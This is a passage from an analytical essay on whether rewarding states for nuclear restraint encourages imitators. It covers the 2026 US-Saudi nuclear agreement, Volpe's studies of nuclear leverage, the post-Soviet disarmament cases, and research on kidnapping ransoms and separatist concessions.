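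Instead of the Additional Protocol, the two governments wrote a special safeguards agreement for the International Atomic Energy Agency to carry out. It gives inspectors access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site, but only to places where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association reads the text as giving inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere in the kingdom. If that is correct, a secret Saudi program would be harder to find than a secret Emirati one.

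The day after announcing the agreement, Trump wrote on social media that there would be no enrichment and that approval depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. Madhani, Binkley and Price (2026), in *Trump signed a nuclear deal with Saudi, then rewrote its terms*, reported the new condition. The agreement's text contains neither the ban nor the condition, and the administration sent it to Congress unchanged in August.

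The agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it, which in practice would require enough votes to override a veto. On December 8, 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block it, according to Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Three Republicans voted to take it up. The agreement was not yet in force then, but the administration could bring it into force before the end of the month.

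Even then, cooperation might be slow to begin. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute, notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and could make the agreement hard to carry out. White House officials still insist that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, but Saudi Arabia has said it will recognize Israel only if Israel makes real progress toward a Palestinian state.

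### A reward for a threat, or a sale

Saudi Arabia talked about building a bomb and obtained looser terms than the Emirates, which gave up enrichment without making any such threat. A government comparing the two could reasonably conclude that the threat helped. If so, Saudi Arabia would have been rewarded for something like feigned interest, although its interest in a bomb may well be sincere.

The history only modestly supports this reading. Saudi Arabia was already negotiating, and had already approved its plan to explore fuel production, before the crown prince spoke to CBS. He also tied the threat to Iran's actions, not to Washington's offers. More than seven years passed between the interview and the American concessions. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in July 2026 that the threat also drew more scrutiny to the kingdom. The administration had to address the crown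 prince's "concerning public statements" in its assessment for Congress.

The terms also look odd as a reward for restraint, because a government rewarding Saudi Arabia for not building a bomb would probably ask for less enrichment, or at least more inspections. The United States asked for neither, apart from the limited safeguards at shared sites.

The commercial explanation is better documented. Sanger and Broad (2026), in *Trump Nuclear Deal Could Let Saudis Enrich Fuel, Make Bombs*, reported that the administration made its concessions so that Westinghouse and other American companies would win much of the work of building two Saudi reactors. State-owned companies from Russia, China, France and South Korea had been competing for that contract. Nour Eid, a researcher on Middle Eastern nuclear programs, said in DW's *US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) that Chinese and Russian bids tend to come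 with fewer conditions. The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to work with "qualified suppliers", mainly American ones. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promoted a "multi-billion-dollar partnership".

Competition is only part of the explanation. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Menton finds that neither has shown much interest in selling it to clients. Russia prefers to sell a reactor with a lifetime supply of fuel, which is more profitable than helping the customer make its own. So if the United States had refused to discuss enrichment, it might have lost the reactor contract, but probably not to a rival offering centrifuges. The commercial benefit is also uncertain. A November 2026 Arms Control Association brief urging senators to reject the agreement cites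 reports that a side letter lets Saudi Arabia choose foreign companies if they offer better terms. The association expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build.

The most plausible explanation is that Saudi Arabia wanted enrichment, Washington wanted the contract, and a study was an easy way to postpone the dispute. Wright has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to the kingdom in the near term, since it has no reactor to fuel. Security probably mattered too. Iran attacked American partners in the Gulf during the 2026 war, which strained relations between Washington and Riyadh, and a 30-year agreement ties the two countries more closely.

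Threats could become more important later. Rosemary Kelanic, of the think tank Defense Priorities, argued in a press statement quoted by DW that the agreement lets Saudi Arabia demand American protection by threatening to build a bomb. Kelanic compared this with West Germany and South Korea, which made progress toward weapons and then received stronger American military guarantees for stopping. If Saudi Arabia won American protection this way, it would be a direct reward for not building a bomb, and other American partners could see it.

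On either reading, the country that refused for ten years got better terms than the one that agreed early. This gives other governments a reason to hold out in negotiations, which is different from a reason to start a program. Few could copy the Saudi approach, though, because Saudi Arabia had an order worth billions of dollars to place and several sellers competing for it.

### What the Emirates has asked for

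The clearest report of an Emirati complaint dates from 2015 and concerns that year's nuclear deal with Iran. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium, while the Emirates, a friend of the United States, had promised not to. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the Associated Press that the Emirati ambassador, Yousef al-Otaiba, had said in a phone call that his country "no longer felt bound" by its promise. According to Royce, al-Otaiba added that America's friends would now want the right to enrich too.

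The story, published in Pakistan by Dawn, also gives reasons for caution. Royce opposed the Iran deal and had been warning that it would spread enrichment across the region. The Emirati embassy said in a one-sentence reply that the government had "not formally changed its views" on the agreement. An American official responsible for nuclear security told Congress he knew of no Emirati request to change it. The equal-terms clause also would not have helped the Emirates much, because it covers peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, whereas the Iran deal exchanged sanctions relief for limits on a program Iran already had.

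If Royce remembered al-Otaiba's words correctly, al-Otaiba privately made a matching demand that his government would not repeat in public. The demand was also mild, since the Emirates did not build an enrichment plant or leave the agreement, and continued to advertise its restraint.

The Saudi agreement gives the Emirates a much better legal argument, because the clause covers agreements of this kind. In July 2026 the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reported that the Emirates was demanding to reopen its terms. But the article quoted no Emirati official and ended with the question of whether Abu Dhabi would use its right. Menton and the Arms Control Association both say only that the Emirates could renegotiate. The reported demand is therefore better treated as a prediction.

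Even a successful request might bring little at first. Equal treatment with Saudi Arabia would mean a two-year study and the chance of American consent, not a plant. The Emirates might also have to decide whether it wanted the Saudi commitment to qualified suppliers along with the Saudi freedom to enrich, and it would lose its distinction of having accepted stricter terms than almost anyone else. Eid told DW that the Emirates had always pursued nuclear power more for the prestige of being the first Arab country to develop it than for military ambitions. A government with that motive might prefer to use the clause to bargain for something else, such as better access to American technology.

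### South Korea's earlier opening

South Korea is the only country whose talks with the United States about enrichment are documented. Its cooperation agreement allows it to enrich uranium to less than 20 percent if a high-level commission of the two governments approves. Washington opposed using that option for years, until Trump reversed the position in November 2025. The two governments are now negotiating the program's size. According to the Arms Control Association, the program will not include American enrichment technology.

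The American reversal came eight months before the Saudi signature, so the published Saudi terms cannot have caused it. The reversal could instead have influenced the Saudi terms. Like the South Korean agreement, the Saudi one allows enrichment up to about 20 percent if both governments approve. But 20 percent is the usual boundary between low and highly enriched uranium, so the shared limit doesn't show that Saudi negotiators asked for South Korea's terms. The Emirates could not invoke South Korea's terms because its clause applies only to the Middle East.

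South Korea's case raises the same doubt about motives as Saudi Arabia's. Washington may have relaxed its position partly to calm the South Korean debate about nuclear weapons that Dalton describes. But South Korea builds reactors at home and competes to sell them abroad, so it has a much more obvious commercial use for enriched uranium than a country without power reactors. Its agreement also already included the option before Trump changed the American position. The outcome of the negotiations could matter to other states, because if South Korea gets a large program, governments with similar agreements will have a recent example to cite.

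### Demands that analysts expect

Critics of the Saudi agreement mention Iran more often than any other country. Trump has suggested that he wants Iran to stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years, and American arms control experts also want it to accept the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association predicts that Iran will agree to neither unless Saudi Arabia has to meet similar standards. Kelanic expects Iran to trust the United States less, make fewer concessions, and perhaps move faster toward a weapon.

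These are American analysts' forecasts, not Iranian demands, but the first is easy to believe. Iran has long objected to restrictions that other treaty members without nuclear weapons don't face, and in 2005 Larijani based a demand for enrichment on terms North Korea had never received. Iranian negotiators could make a stronger argument from the Saudi text. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that the United States had just attacked Iran over the same technology it offered Saudi Arabia.

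It would be harder to show that the Saudi terms changed what Iran would accept. Iran wanted to enrich long before Saudi Arabia negotiated for the right, and it has since fought a war in which enrichment was a central issue. If Iran rejects a long suspension and cites Saudi Arabia, it will be on record demanding matching terms, but it might well have refused anyway. Kelanic's warning about a faster weapons program has the same problem, because the attacks themselves gave Iran a strong reason to want a deterrent.

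Other predictions concern the wider region. Zengerle (2026) reports in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that the senators who sponsored the blocking resolution called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race". Kikar HaShabbat wrote that Turkey and Egypt were now demanding similar terms, but gave no source or example. A regional race would also take time, since Eid estimates that Saudi Arabia will need 10 to 20 years to develop even nuclear power.

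The Arms Control Association also expects the agreement to set a precedent for other suppliers. In 2011 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to discourage sales of enrichment technology to countries without an Additional Protocol or a comparable safeguards arrangement. Russia or China could claim an exception for a partner of its own if Washington makes one for Saudi Arabia, much as critics warned after the exemption for India. The guidelines are not binding, so the precedent would mainly help such a seller answer American objections. Russia or China could cite the Saudi agreement as soon as it takes effect, even though the United States could not transfer the technology until the joint study ends, in late 2028 at the earliest.

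## Have states started or feigned nuclear programs in order to be paid?

In 1975 the CIA noticed that several American allies were using their nuclear programs to gain leverage over Washington, and it predicted that this would become more common. Governments have continued to bargain this way. But a government can bargain over a plant it built for another reason, so it matters why each program began.

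### Seven governments that bargained

Volpe's 2015 dissertation looked for governments that had enrichment or reprocessing technology, or were close to having it, and that openly or privately tied a demand to their nuclear future. Seven countries met both conditions. Iraq was excluded because Saddam Hussein wanted a weapon, not a payment, and Argentina and Brazil were excluded because they made no such threats.

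| Country | Original purpose of the program | What it bargained for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Civil power | Military help from the United States | Some gains in the 1960s |
| West Germany | Civil power | Concessions for signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Minor American concessions |
| Japan | Civil power | The return of Okinawa and other islands | Got the islands back by 1972 |
| Pakistan | Weapons | American military and economic aid | Got aid and built weapons anyway |
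| North Korea | Weapons | Energy, aid and political concessions | A deal in 1994, weapons later |
| Libya | Weapons | Sanctions relief and normal relations | Gave up the program in 2003 |
| Iran | The option of weapons | Sanctions relief and security guarantees | An interim deal in 2013 |

Volpe thinks the CIA's prediction came true. But three countries on this list were already bargaining by 1975, and only four more began in the next forty years, so the practice does not seem to have become more frequent.

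None of the seven programs appears to have begun as a way to win concessions. Volpe, borrowing a phrase from the Korea specialist Victor Cha, writes that countries rarely seek this technology "simply to accumulate negotiating chips". Italy came closest to feigning interest. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, whom Volpe quotes, found that Italian diplomats kept raising the question of atomic weapons because they expected diplomatic benefits, without really intending to build any. But they were making use of a civil nuclear industry that Italy already had.

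Pakistan bargained over a nuclear program it meant to finish, not one it had started or feigned in order to be paid. It offered restraint in return for American aid in the late 1970s and 1980s, but by 1985 it was producing weapons-grade uranium in quantity. The aid is also doubtful evidence that nuclear threats pay, because the United States had another reason to give it. Dalton recalls that Washington overlooked Pakistan's weapons work in the 1980s to keep Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

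Volpe chose these cases to find out when bargaining succeeds. They can't show how often rewarding one state leads another to start a program, because they exclude every government that saw another state rewarded and didn't start one.

### Too little capability and too much

A government that wants payment for restraint has to convince others both that it might build a bomb and that it will not do so if paid. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, describes a "sweet spot" where a state has enough technology to make the threat believable but not so much that others doubt the promise.

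South Korea's nuclear program was too undeveloped to give it much leverage. In 1975, worried that the United States was reducing its commitments in Asia, South Korea used contracts for a French reactor and reprocessing plant to pressure Washington. American officials replied that going ahead would put the entire security relationship in doubt, and South Korea canceled the reprocessing contract. A program at this stage is easy to stop because foreign suppliers can withdraw and there may be only one building to bomb.

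Too much capability also makes a deal harder. A state that already has enough material for a bomb could take the payment and build one before anyone had time to react, so the payer asks for more, such as dismantled plants and intrusive inspections. By then the state is less willing to agree, because it has spent heavily, its engineers are finally making progress, and officials and military officers have built careers on the program. A former American official told Volpe that North Korea seemed to have decided by 2007 that "the juice was not worth the squeeze".

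Between these extremes, a state can make its promise more convincing by leaving its plants exposed to attack, relying on foreign fuel or asking a third country to guarantee the deal. It gives up less by taking such steps when its program is small.

This makes imitation harder than it looks. Volpe notes that Japan took eight years to get its first centrifuge plant running with foreign help, while Iran, which had to buy much of its equipment secretly, took seventeen. In the earlier example, a program cost $4 billion, including the expected punishment, and a payer would give $5 billion to stop it. If the government spreads the cost evenly over construction and collects only at the end, then at a 5 percent interest rate a seventeen-year program costs about $2.7 billion in present value and earns $2.2 billion, so it loses money even if payment is certain. An eight-year program costs $3.2 billion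 and earns $3.4 billion, so it is worth starting only if the government is more than 95 percent sure of payment. A government that also wanted the capability for its own defense would need much less incentive.

Volpe's evidence for the sweet spot is suggestive but limited. The dissertation classifies eleven rounds of bargaining by the severity of the threat and the strength of the promise. Five of the eight rounds with a moderate threat ended in a deal, compared with one of the three with a severe threat. All six rounds with a strong promise ended in a deal, and none of the five with a weak promise did. This perfect split may come partly from the classification, because a promise is easier to call strong once the other side has accepted it.

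In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) again examined why threatening to build nuclear weapons won concessions for some states and failed for many others. The book adds West Germany to the dissertation's three main cases, Japan, North Korea and Iran. According to New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*, the book again finds that more capacity to build weapons does not bring more bargaining power.

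### Japan and Okinawa

Japan, which had little oil or coal, began its nuclear program in the 1950s to secure its energy supply. The United States had governed Okinawa, where it had an important military base, and the smaller Bonin Islands since the Second World War. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi asked for the islands back. He also told his cabinet that nothing prevented Japan from using nuclear weapons in self-defense. Japan had no means of making bomb material at the time, and the United States kept the islands.

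Eisaku Sato, who became prime minister in November 1964, had more leverage. Japan was building up its nuclear industry and planning a reprocessing plant, and China had just tested its first bomb. In January 1965 Sato told the American ambassador that it was "only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons". Days later, in Washington, he raised China's bomb and the return of the islands in the same conversation, but insisted that Japan's policy was not to build weapons. American officials took the possibility seriously, and a government study that June estimated that Japan could test a device as early as 1971 and then make ten to thirty weapons a year.

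Japan gradually made the link between the two issues explicit. In March 1967 its foreign minister indicated that it would make no further nuclear commitments until the United States gave up the islands. In November 1967 President Johnson agreed to return the Bonins. Japan declined to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it opened in 1968, and in August 1969 another foreign minister, Kiichi Aichi, told the US secretary of state that Japan would sign only after a deal on Okinawa. That November, President Nixon agreed to return Okinawa. Japan signed the treaty in February 1970 and recovered the island in 1972.

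Japan is the best-documented case of a government profiting from an interest in nuclear weapons that it at least exaggerated. Volpe thinks Japan had little to gain from weapons, since they would have endangered its trade and its alliance with the United States. But its nuclear program was for electricity, and Japanese leaders had wanted the islands back since at least 1951. Volpe reports no sign that Sato got the idea from a payment to another country.

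The nuclear hints may also have had less effect than the order of events suggests. In April 1967 the American embassy in Tokyo warned that policy on Okinawa was close to becoming unworkable. That autumn Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Sato that the islands were "bound to revert to Japan", and that the real issue was the American bases. The hints probably improved Japan's terms and may have hastened the return, but Washington already had good reasons to return the islands.

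The case also makes it harder to tell an empty threat from a believable one. Japan began building its reprocessing plant only in 1971 and first ran it in 1977, but Volpe counts it as having the necessary capability in the mid-1960s because it was an industrial country with trained engineers and French designs. He does not count South Korea's French contracts as enough. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that a rich country with a good civil industry might profit from feigned interest without having a working plant.

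Japan was partly trading its signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italy and West Germany were also bargaining over the treaty, and a country could delay signing without starting any new nuclear work. That opportunity largely disappeared as nearly every government joined.

### Iran's bargaining

In 1979, Iran's new rulers saw the shah's nuclear program as a waste of money, not a bargaining chip. They stripped the atomic agency of its budget and broke contracts with European companies. Volpe dates their change of mind to 1981, when Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor drew Iran's attention to the nuclear ambitions of Iraq, with which it was at war. Iraqi chemical weapons and missile attacks later strengthened the case for a deterrent.

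Serious bargaining over Iran's nuclear program began only after a secret enrichment site at Natanz was exposed in August 2002. Iran was then trying to escape the danger its program had created. Between 2003 and 2005 it negotiated with European governments but would not give up enrichment. In October 2009 it accepted a plan to exchange enriched uranium for reactor fuel, then backed out. Volpe compares Iranian policy to a pendulum, swinging between attempts to limit the harm the program caused Iran through diplomacy and periods of rapid construction, and these swings made any Iranian promise hard to believe.

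In November 2013 Iran agreed to temporary limits in return for some sanctions relief, and the United States let it keep enriching uranium during the deal. The United States had rejected a similar offer in 2005, when Iran had far fewer centrifuges. Volpe concedes that by 2015 Iran could arguably get more for limiting enrichment than it would have received in 2004 for abandoning it. This counts against the argument that states with less nuclear capability get better bargains, and other governments could learn from it to build more before negotiating.

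But the net gain was much smaller. Iran's economy shrank by about 5 percent in 2013, and much of what it won was relief from sanctions that its program had provoked. A government not under sanctions can't profit from getting them lifted. It could be tempted by the other concession, permission to enrich, but mainly if it wanted to enrich anyway.

### Paying before there is a plant

*Atomic Inducements* proposes rewarding allies that have no enrichment or reprocessing plant. If bargains become harder as programs grow, it makes sense to pay early. Volpe argued that other ways of stopping allies from building these plants were becoming less effective. Allies could buy from France, Russia and eventually China, which attached fewer conditions than the United States, and sanctions against a friendly country would also hurt Washington. The proposal suited newcomers such as Saudi Arabia and Jordan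 better than Japan and South Korea, which were unlikely to give up their mature programs for payment.

Volpe expected the moral hazard described earlier, and also expected countries in the Non-Aligned Movement to resist legally binding promises. In the dissertation, a state without the technology usually can't make a threat worth paying to stop. Under the buyout plan, it wouldn't need to make a threat, so many more countries could ask for money.

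Whether early payment is worthwhile depends on how many of the newcomers asking for it would really have built plants. Suppose an early package costs 1, buying out a finished plant costs 8, and twenty newcomers ask for the package. Paying them all costs 20, while waiting to buy out finished plants costs 16 if two newcomers would have built them and 24 if three would have. Early payment looks better if some governments would refuse to sell a finished plant at any price, but worse if ministers hint at enrichment to get a bigger package, which is easy to do.

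No one has tried the plan on the scale Volpe suggested. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment for a modest reward, and Saudi Arabia, which had hinted that it might build a bomb, got an agreement that does not rule out enrichment.

### Three states with Soviet missiles

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were left with long-range nuclear missiles on their territory, as was Russia. Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Because the three states had not started weapons programs of their own, their cases can't show whether paying one state leads others to start programs. They are still a good test of whether one state's terms spread to others, since all three held the same kinds of weapons and negotiated with the same governments.

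In May 1992 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Belarus joined in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994, but Ukraine held out for more. In November 1993 its parliament attached conditions to disarmament, including security guarantees and compensation for the warheads. A joint statement by the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents in January 1994 met some of these demands. Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia and receive fuel for its power stations in return, along with security assurances once it had joined the treaty. It joined that December.

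Kazakhstan and Belarus also received the main terms offered to Ukraine. The January statement promised all three compensation for the uranium in the warheads. On December 5, 1994, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed nearly identical security assurances for each of them. Belarus, which had joined the treaty more than a year earlier, thus received almost the same assurances as Ukraine, which had held out. Ukraine received the most American money for dismantling, but it also had the most missiles to destroy.

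Ukraine's resistance helped set the terms for everyone, though the others were not simply copying it, since Kazakhstan had sought security guarantees of its own. Extending those terms to the early signers had much the same effect as the Emirati equal-terms clause, and made each concession to Ukraine more expensive.

The cost was bearable because nobody else could join the queue. No fourth country could inherit Soviet missiles in order to claim compensation.

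### Programs begun after 1994 and 2005

If payments encouraged many countries to start weapons programs, more programs should have begun after North Korea's deal in 1994 and India's in 2005. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's widely used 2004 dataset covers 1945 to 2000 and dates the start of every weapons program in that period to before 1994, including those of Iraq, Iran and North Korea, which began in the 1980s. Later research has identified two programs that may have started between the two deals.

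Libya best fits the worry that states will pursue nuclear programs in order to be paid. It had wanted nuclear weapons since the 1970s, but it later told inspectors that it had decided in 1995, the year after North Korea's deal, to revive its program. Volpe records that Libya bought a complete centrifuge plant in the late 1990s, tested a few machines in 2000, and traded the whole program for sanctions relief and normal relations in 2003. These steps are consistent with an attempt to copy North Korea's deal.

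Libya's conduct in the negotiations suggests that it did not revive its nuclear program in order to trade it away. Its officials at first offered only their chemical weapons and ballistic missiles, and Volpe thinks they may not have expected to have to discuss the nuclear program. A government that had bought centrifuges to trade them away would surely have mentioned them. Volpe sees the offer as an attempt to prevent the regime's overthrow and escape sanctions. That motive explains the deal well but leaves open why Libya had revived the program.

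The other candidate is Syria. American intelligence officials said in 2008 that North Korea had been helping Syria since about 1997 and that construction of a secret reactor had begun in 2001. Israel destroyed the building in 2007. Those dates fall after the 1994 deal with North Korea, but Syria never offered to trade the reactor and denied that it existed. The closest connection to the deal is that North Korea, the supplier, was receiving fuel oil for freezing its own reactors.

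There is no well-established case of a new weapons program beginning after 2005. Outsiders accused Myanmar of starting one around 2010 but never proved it. The six friendly countries on Dalton's 2026 list were only debating nuclear weapons.

Acquisitions of nuclear weapons show a similar decline. Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), found that seven states acquired them between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, or roughly one every four years, then one every eight, then one in 24. These figures are weaker evidence about payment than lists of program starts, because a state may finish a bomb decades after deciding to build it. North Korea, the most recent state to acquire one, began its program long before its 1994 deal.

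### Sanctions and other reasons for the decline

The threat of punishment may explain much of the decline. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in a 2014 article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, that researchers had underrated sanctions by looking only at the countries that were sanctioned. A government that expects sanctions to be ruinous never starts a program, so those researchers did not count its restraint as a success. The governments that do start have little to lose from sanctions, which rarely stop them.

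Miller tested this with data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programs, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. After that, countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection were less likely to start weapons programs. Sanctions still mostly failed against programs already under way.

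Sanctions can make a nuclear program cost a dependent country more than any likely payment. If they raise the cost of the $4 billion program to $5.5 billion, the government loses money even if it is certain to be paid $5 billion. The temptation to start a program for payment should therefore be greatest for isolated governments such as North Korea's, which have less to fear from American sanctions. Dependent allies have more reason to feign interest, as Italy did, or to ask for better terms without building anything.

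This protection depends on Washington's willingness to punish its allies. Dalton warns that if an ally sought the bomb, the United States would have to choose between tolerating it and imposing sanctions that could end the alliance. If the United States tolerated it, Miller's finding would be a poor guide to what other allies did next.

Gheorghe explains the decline differently. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other to get sensitive technology on easy terms. The United States and the Soviet Union began to restrict this trade together in the 1970s, and after 1991 the United States was powerful enough to restrict much of it alone. On this account, some governments that wanted a bomb could not buy what they needed. A payment to North Korea might have made them keener to build one, but they would still have lacked the technology.

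### How little a low count proves

So few states start nuclear programs that even a large effect of payment could go unnoticed. Suppose that, without payments, one state would start a program every twenty years on average, and that visible payments double the rate. The chance of seeing at most one new program in twenty years is then about 74 percent without payments and 41 percent with them. The chance of seeing exactly one is 37 percent without payments and 27 percent with them. Seeing at most one new program in twenty years would therefore be evidence against a huge surge, but it could easily happen even if payments had doubled the rate.

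The deals also came while other pressures were pushing down the number of nuclear programs. If sanctions and export controls prevented four programs while payments encouraged one, the number would fall even though the payments had done harm. There is no obvious comparison group either, because every government could read about North Korea's deal in the newspapers.

Datasets of weapons programs are also designed to record real efforts, so they leave out a minister who hints at a bomb to get a better alliance, unless researchers mistake the hint for a program. Japan's bargaining over Okinawa became clear only when the United States declassified records of private meetings, and comparable records for deals made since 1994 mostly remain closed.

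A rise in the number of programs would be just as hard to interpret. Gheorghe expects nuclear weapons to spread more quickly as power becomes more evenly divided among several countries, because rival great powers will find it harder to cooperate in restraining suppliers. Gheorghe made this prediction seven years before the two governments signed the Saudi agreement of 2026, so critics could end up blaming the agreement's terms for new programs that might have started anyway.

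## Ransoms, separatists and laboratory games: statistical tests of the same fear

Governments start nuclear weapons programs too rarely for statistics to show whether payments encourage them. But terrorists have taken many hundreds of foreign hostages since 1970, and hundreds of ethnic minorities live in countries where another group might win self-rule. Researchers have used both kinds of case to test whether giving in to one claimant attracts others. They have also paid students to play the chain-store game in the lab to test the same idea.

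### Ransoms and the next kidnapping

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied political kidnappings worldwide from 1978 to 2013. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which say they never pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries that reportedly do pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They estimated how often terrorists kidnapped citizens of each group, allowing the rate to jump at certain dates, and measured how the rate responded to earlier concessions.

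They found that concessions encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the set of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) reports that Sandler described this as "trading one for one". Each hostage a government recovers by giving in leads to about one new abduction, so the kidnappings would never end if governments gave in every time. Brandt and Sandler (2009) had also found in an earlier study, *Hostage taking*, that past concessions generated more new kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

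The three sets of countries differed less in practice than in their official policies. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018), a review for the American research organization RAND, reports that from 2001 to 2013 kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 percent of cases involving Americans and 10.4 percent involving Britons, compared with 23.8 percent for the ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. Some of the American cases may involve concessions by other governments.

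Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s and has helped private clients in ransom cases, found little evidence that the American policy of refusing concessions protects Americans. Kidnappers took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, more than twice as many as they took from Britain (149), France (143) or Germany (108). President Nixon announced the policy in 1973, but the number of Americans kidnapped fell only from 78 in the 1970s to 66 in the 1980s, then rose to 118 in the 1990s. Brandt and colleagues could accept all of this, because they argue only that terrorists would have taken even more Americans if the United States had paid. Sandler told Horner that Americans would be the main target "no matter what we do".

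Jenkins gives several reasons a refusal might not deter kidnappers. They may not have heard of it, or may not believe it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon, and the captors took more people to trade. Some kidnappers mainly want publicity or protection from bombing. Others expect someone else to pay. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

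Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it. In September 1969 Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. It freed 40 for the German ambassador the following June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. In 1971 Turkish guerrillas imitating the Latin American groups kidnapped four American airmen and demanded $400,000.

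But kidnappings continued in Uruguay too, although its government refused to negotiate. By the mid-1970s they had declined in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina, mainly because the governments had crushed the groups responsible, often brutally. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers and sentences are severe. This is good evidence that paying does not have to encourage imitators where punishment is likely, and it fits Miller's finding that the threat of sanctions kept dependent countries from starting nuclear programs.

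### Why the kidnapping studies disagree

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The hostages taken since 2001 included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Loertscher and Milton, in a 2015 West Point study that Jenkins reviews, likewise concluded that jihadist groups tend to seize whoever they can reach.

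Totals like these can mislead because they don't account for how many people from each country were at risk of kidnapping. Suppose 200,000 Americans and 50,000 French citizens work in dangerous places, and kidnappers seize 200 Americans and 100 French citizens. The American total would be higher, even though each French worker faced twice the risk.

Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each set of countries over time, but exposure can change over time too. They found that concessions raised the kidnapping rate for the European Union after 2006 and for the ten paying countries after 2008. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda seized a number of hostages in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons. This seems the most serious objection to the estimate, because where the group operated could explain some of the increase attributed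 to ransoms. More recently, the number of foreigners in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, has fallen sharply. Militants there have turned to kidnapping local civilians, according to The Africanists' *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry*. The number of Western hostages could therefore fall even if no government changed its policy.

It is also unclear how much of the increase is imitation. A ransom buys weapons and pays fighters, so the group that receives it can kidnap more people even if nobody else learns from the payment. The totals combine repeat kidnappings by paid groups with kidnappings by groups that had only seen others get paid. The nuclear equivalent would be counting North Korea's later demands together with new programs elsewhere.

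Newer research has only begun to separate these effects. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* (Liu and Eisner, 2024) distinguishes whether insurgents kidnap at all from how often they do it, and describes their motives as poorly understood. Insight Threat Intel's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarizes a study of two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023. The study compared changes in attacks by a group that had received a ransom with changes in attacks by one that had not. Attacks increased after some payments but not others, and there were few payments to study. The study also examined only what paid groups do with the money and did not test whether other groups copy them.

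Even if ransoms attract kidnappers, refusing to pay may lead to more deaths. New America found that eight in ten European Union hostages held by jihadist groups were freed, compared with one in four Americans. Suppose that under a policy of refusal there are 100 kidnappings and 75 of the hostages are never freed. If paying causes 87 percent more kidnappings, the highest of the estimates, there are 187 hostages, but only about 37 are never freed. Paying would lose as many hostages as refusing only if kidnappings rose to almost four times their original number. This calculation probably overstates the case for paying. It leaves out the people terrorists kill using the ransom money, and it assumes that policy explains the whole difference in release rates, although jihadists' hostility toward the United States must explain some of it.

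### Governments and separatists

In many countries, several ethnic minorities might each demand self-rule, so a government that grants it to one has to consider the rest. Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, used data on all separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were less likely to compromise when the country had more ethnic groups and when the land those groups might claim was more valuable. The reputation models predict this, since a reputation for refusing is worth more when more claimants are still to come. Walter's later *Reputation and Civil War* argued that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to deter its other minorities from seceding.

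This evidence shows how governments behave, but not whether minorities imitate each other. Governments may also refuse for other reasons. Butt (2017), in *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?*, argues that they respond to the danger a breakaway state would pose to their external security. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) tested Walter's explanation on a new dataset of separatist demands and could not confirm it.

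Forsberg (2013) tested imitation more directly in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?* and found that, from 1989 to 2004, ethnic groups were no more likely to take up arms after a nearby group had won territorial concessions. Walter had found the opposite in a separate study of armed separatist challenges.

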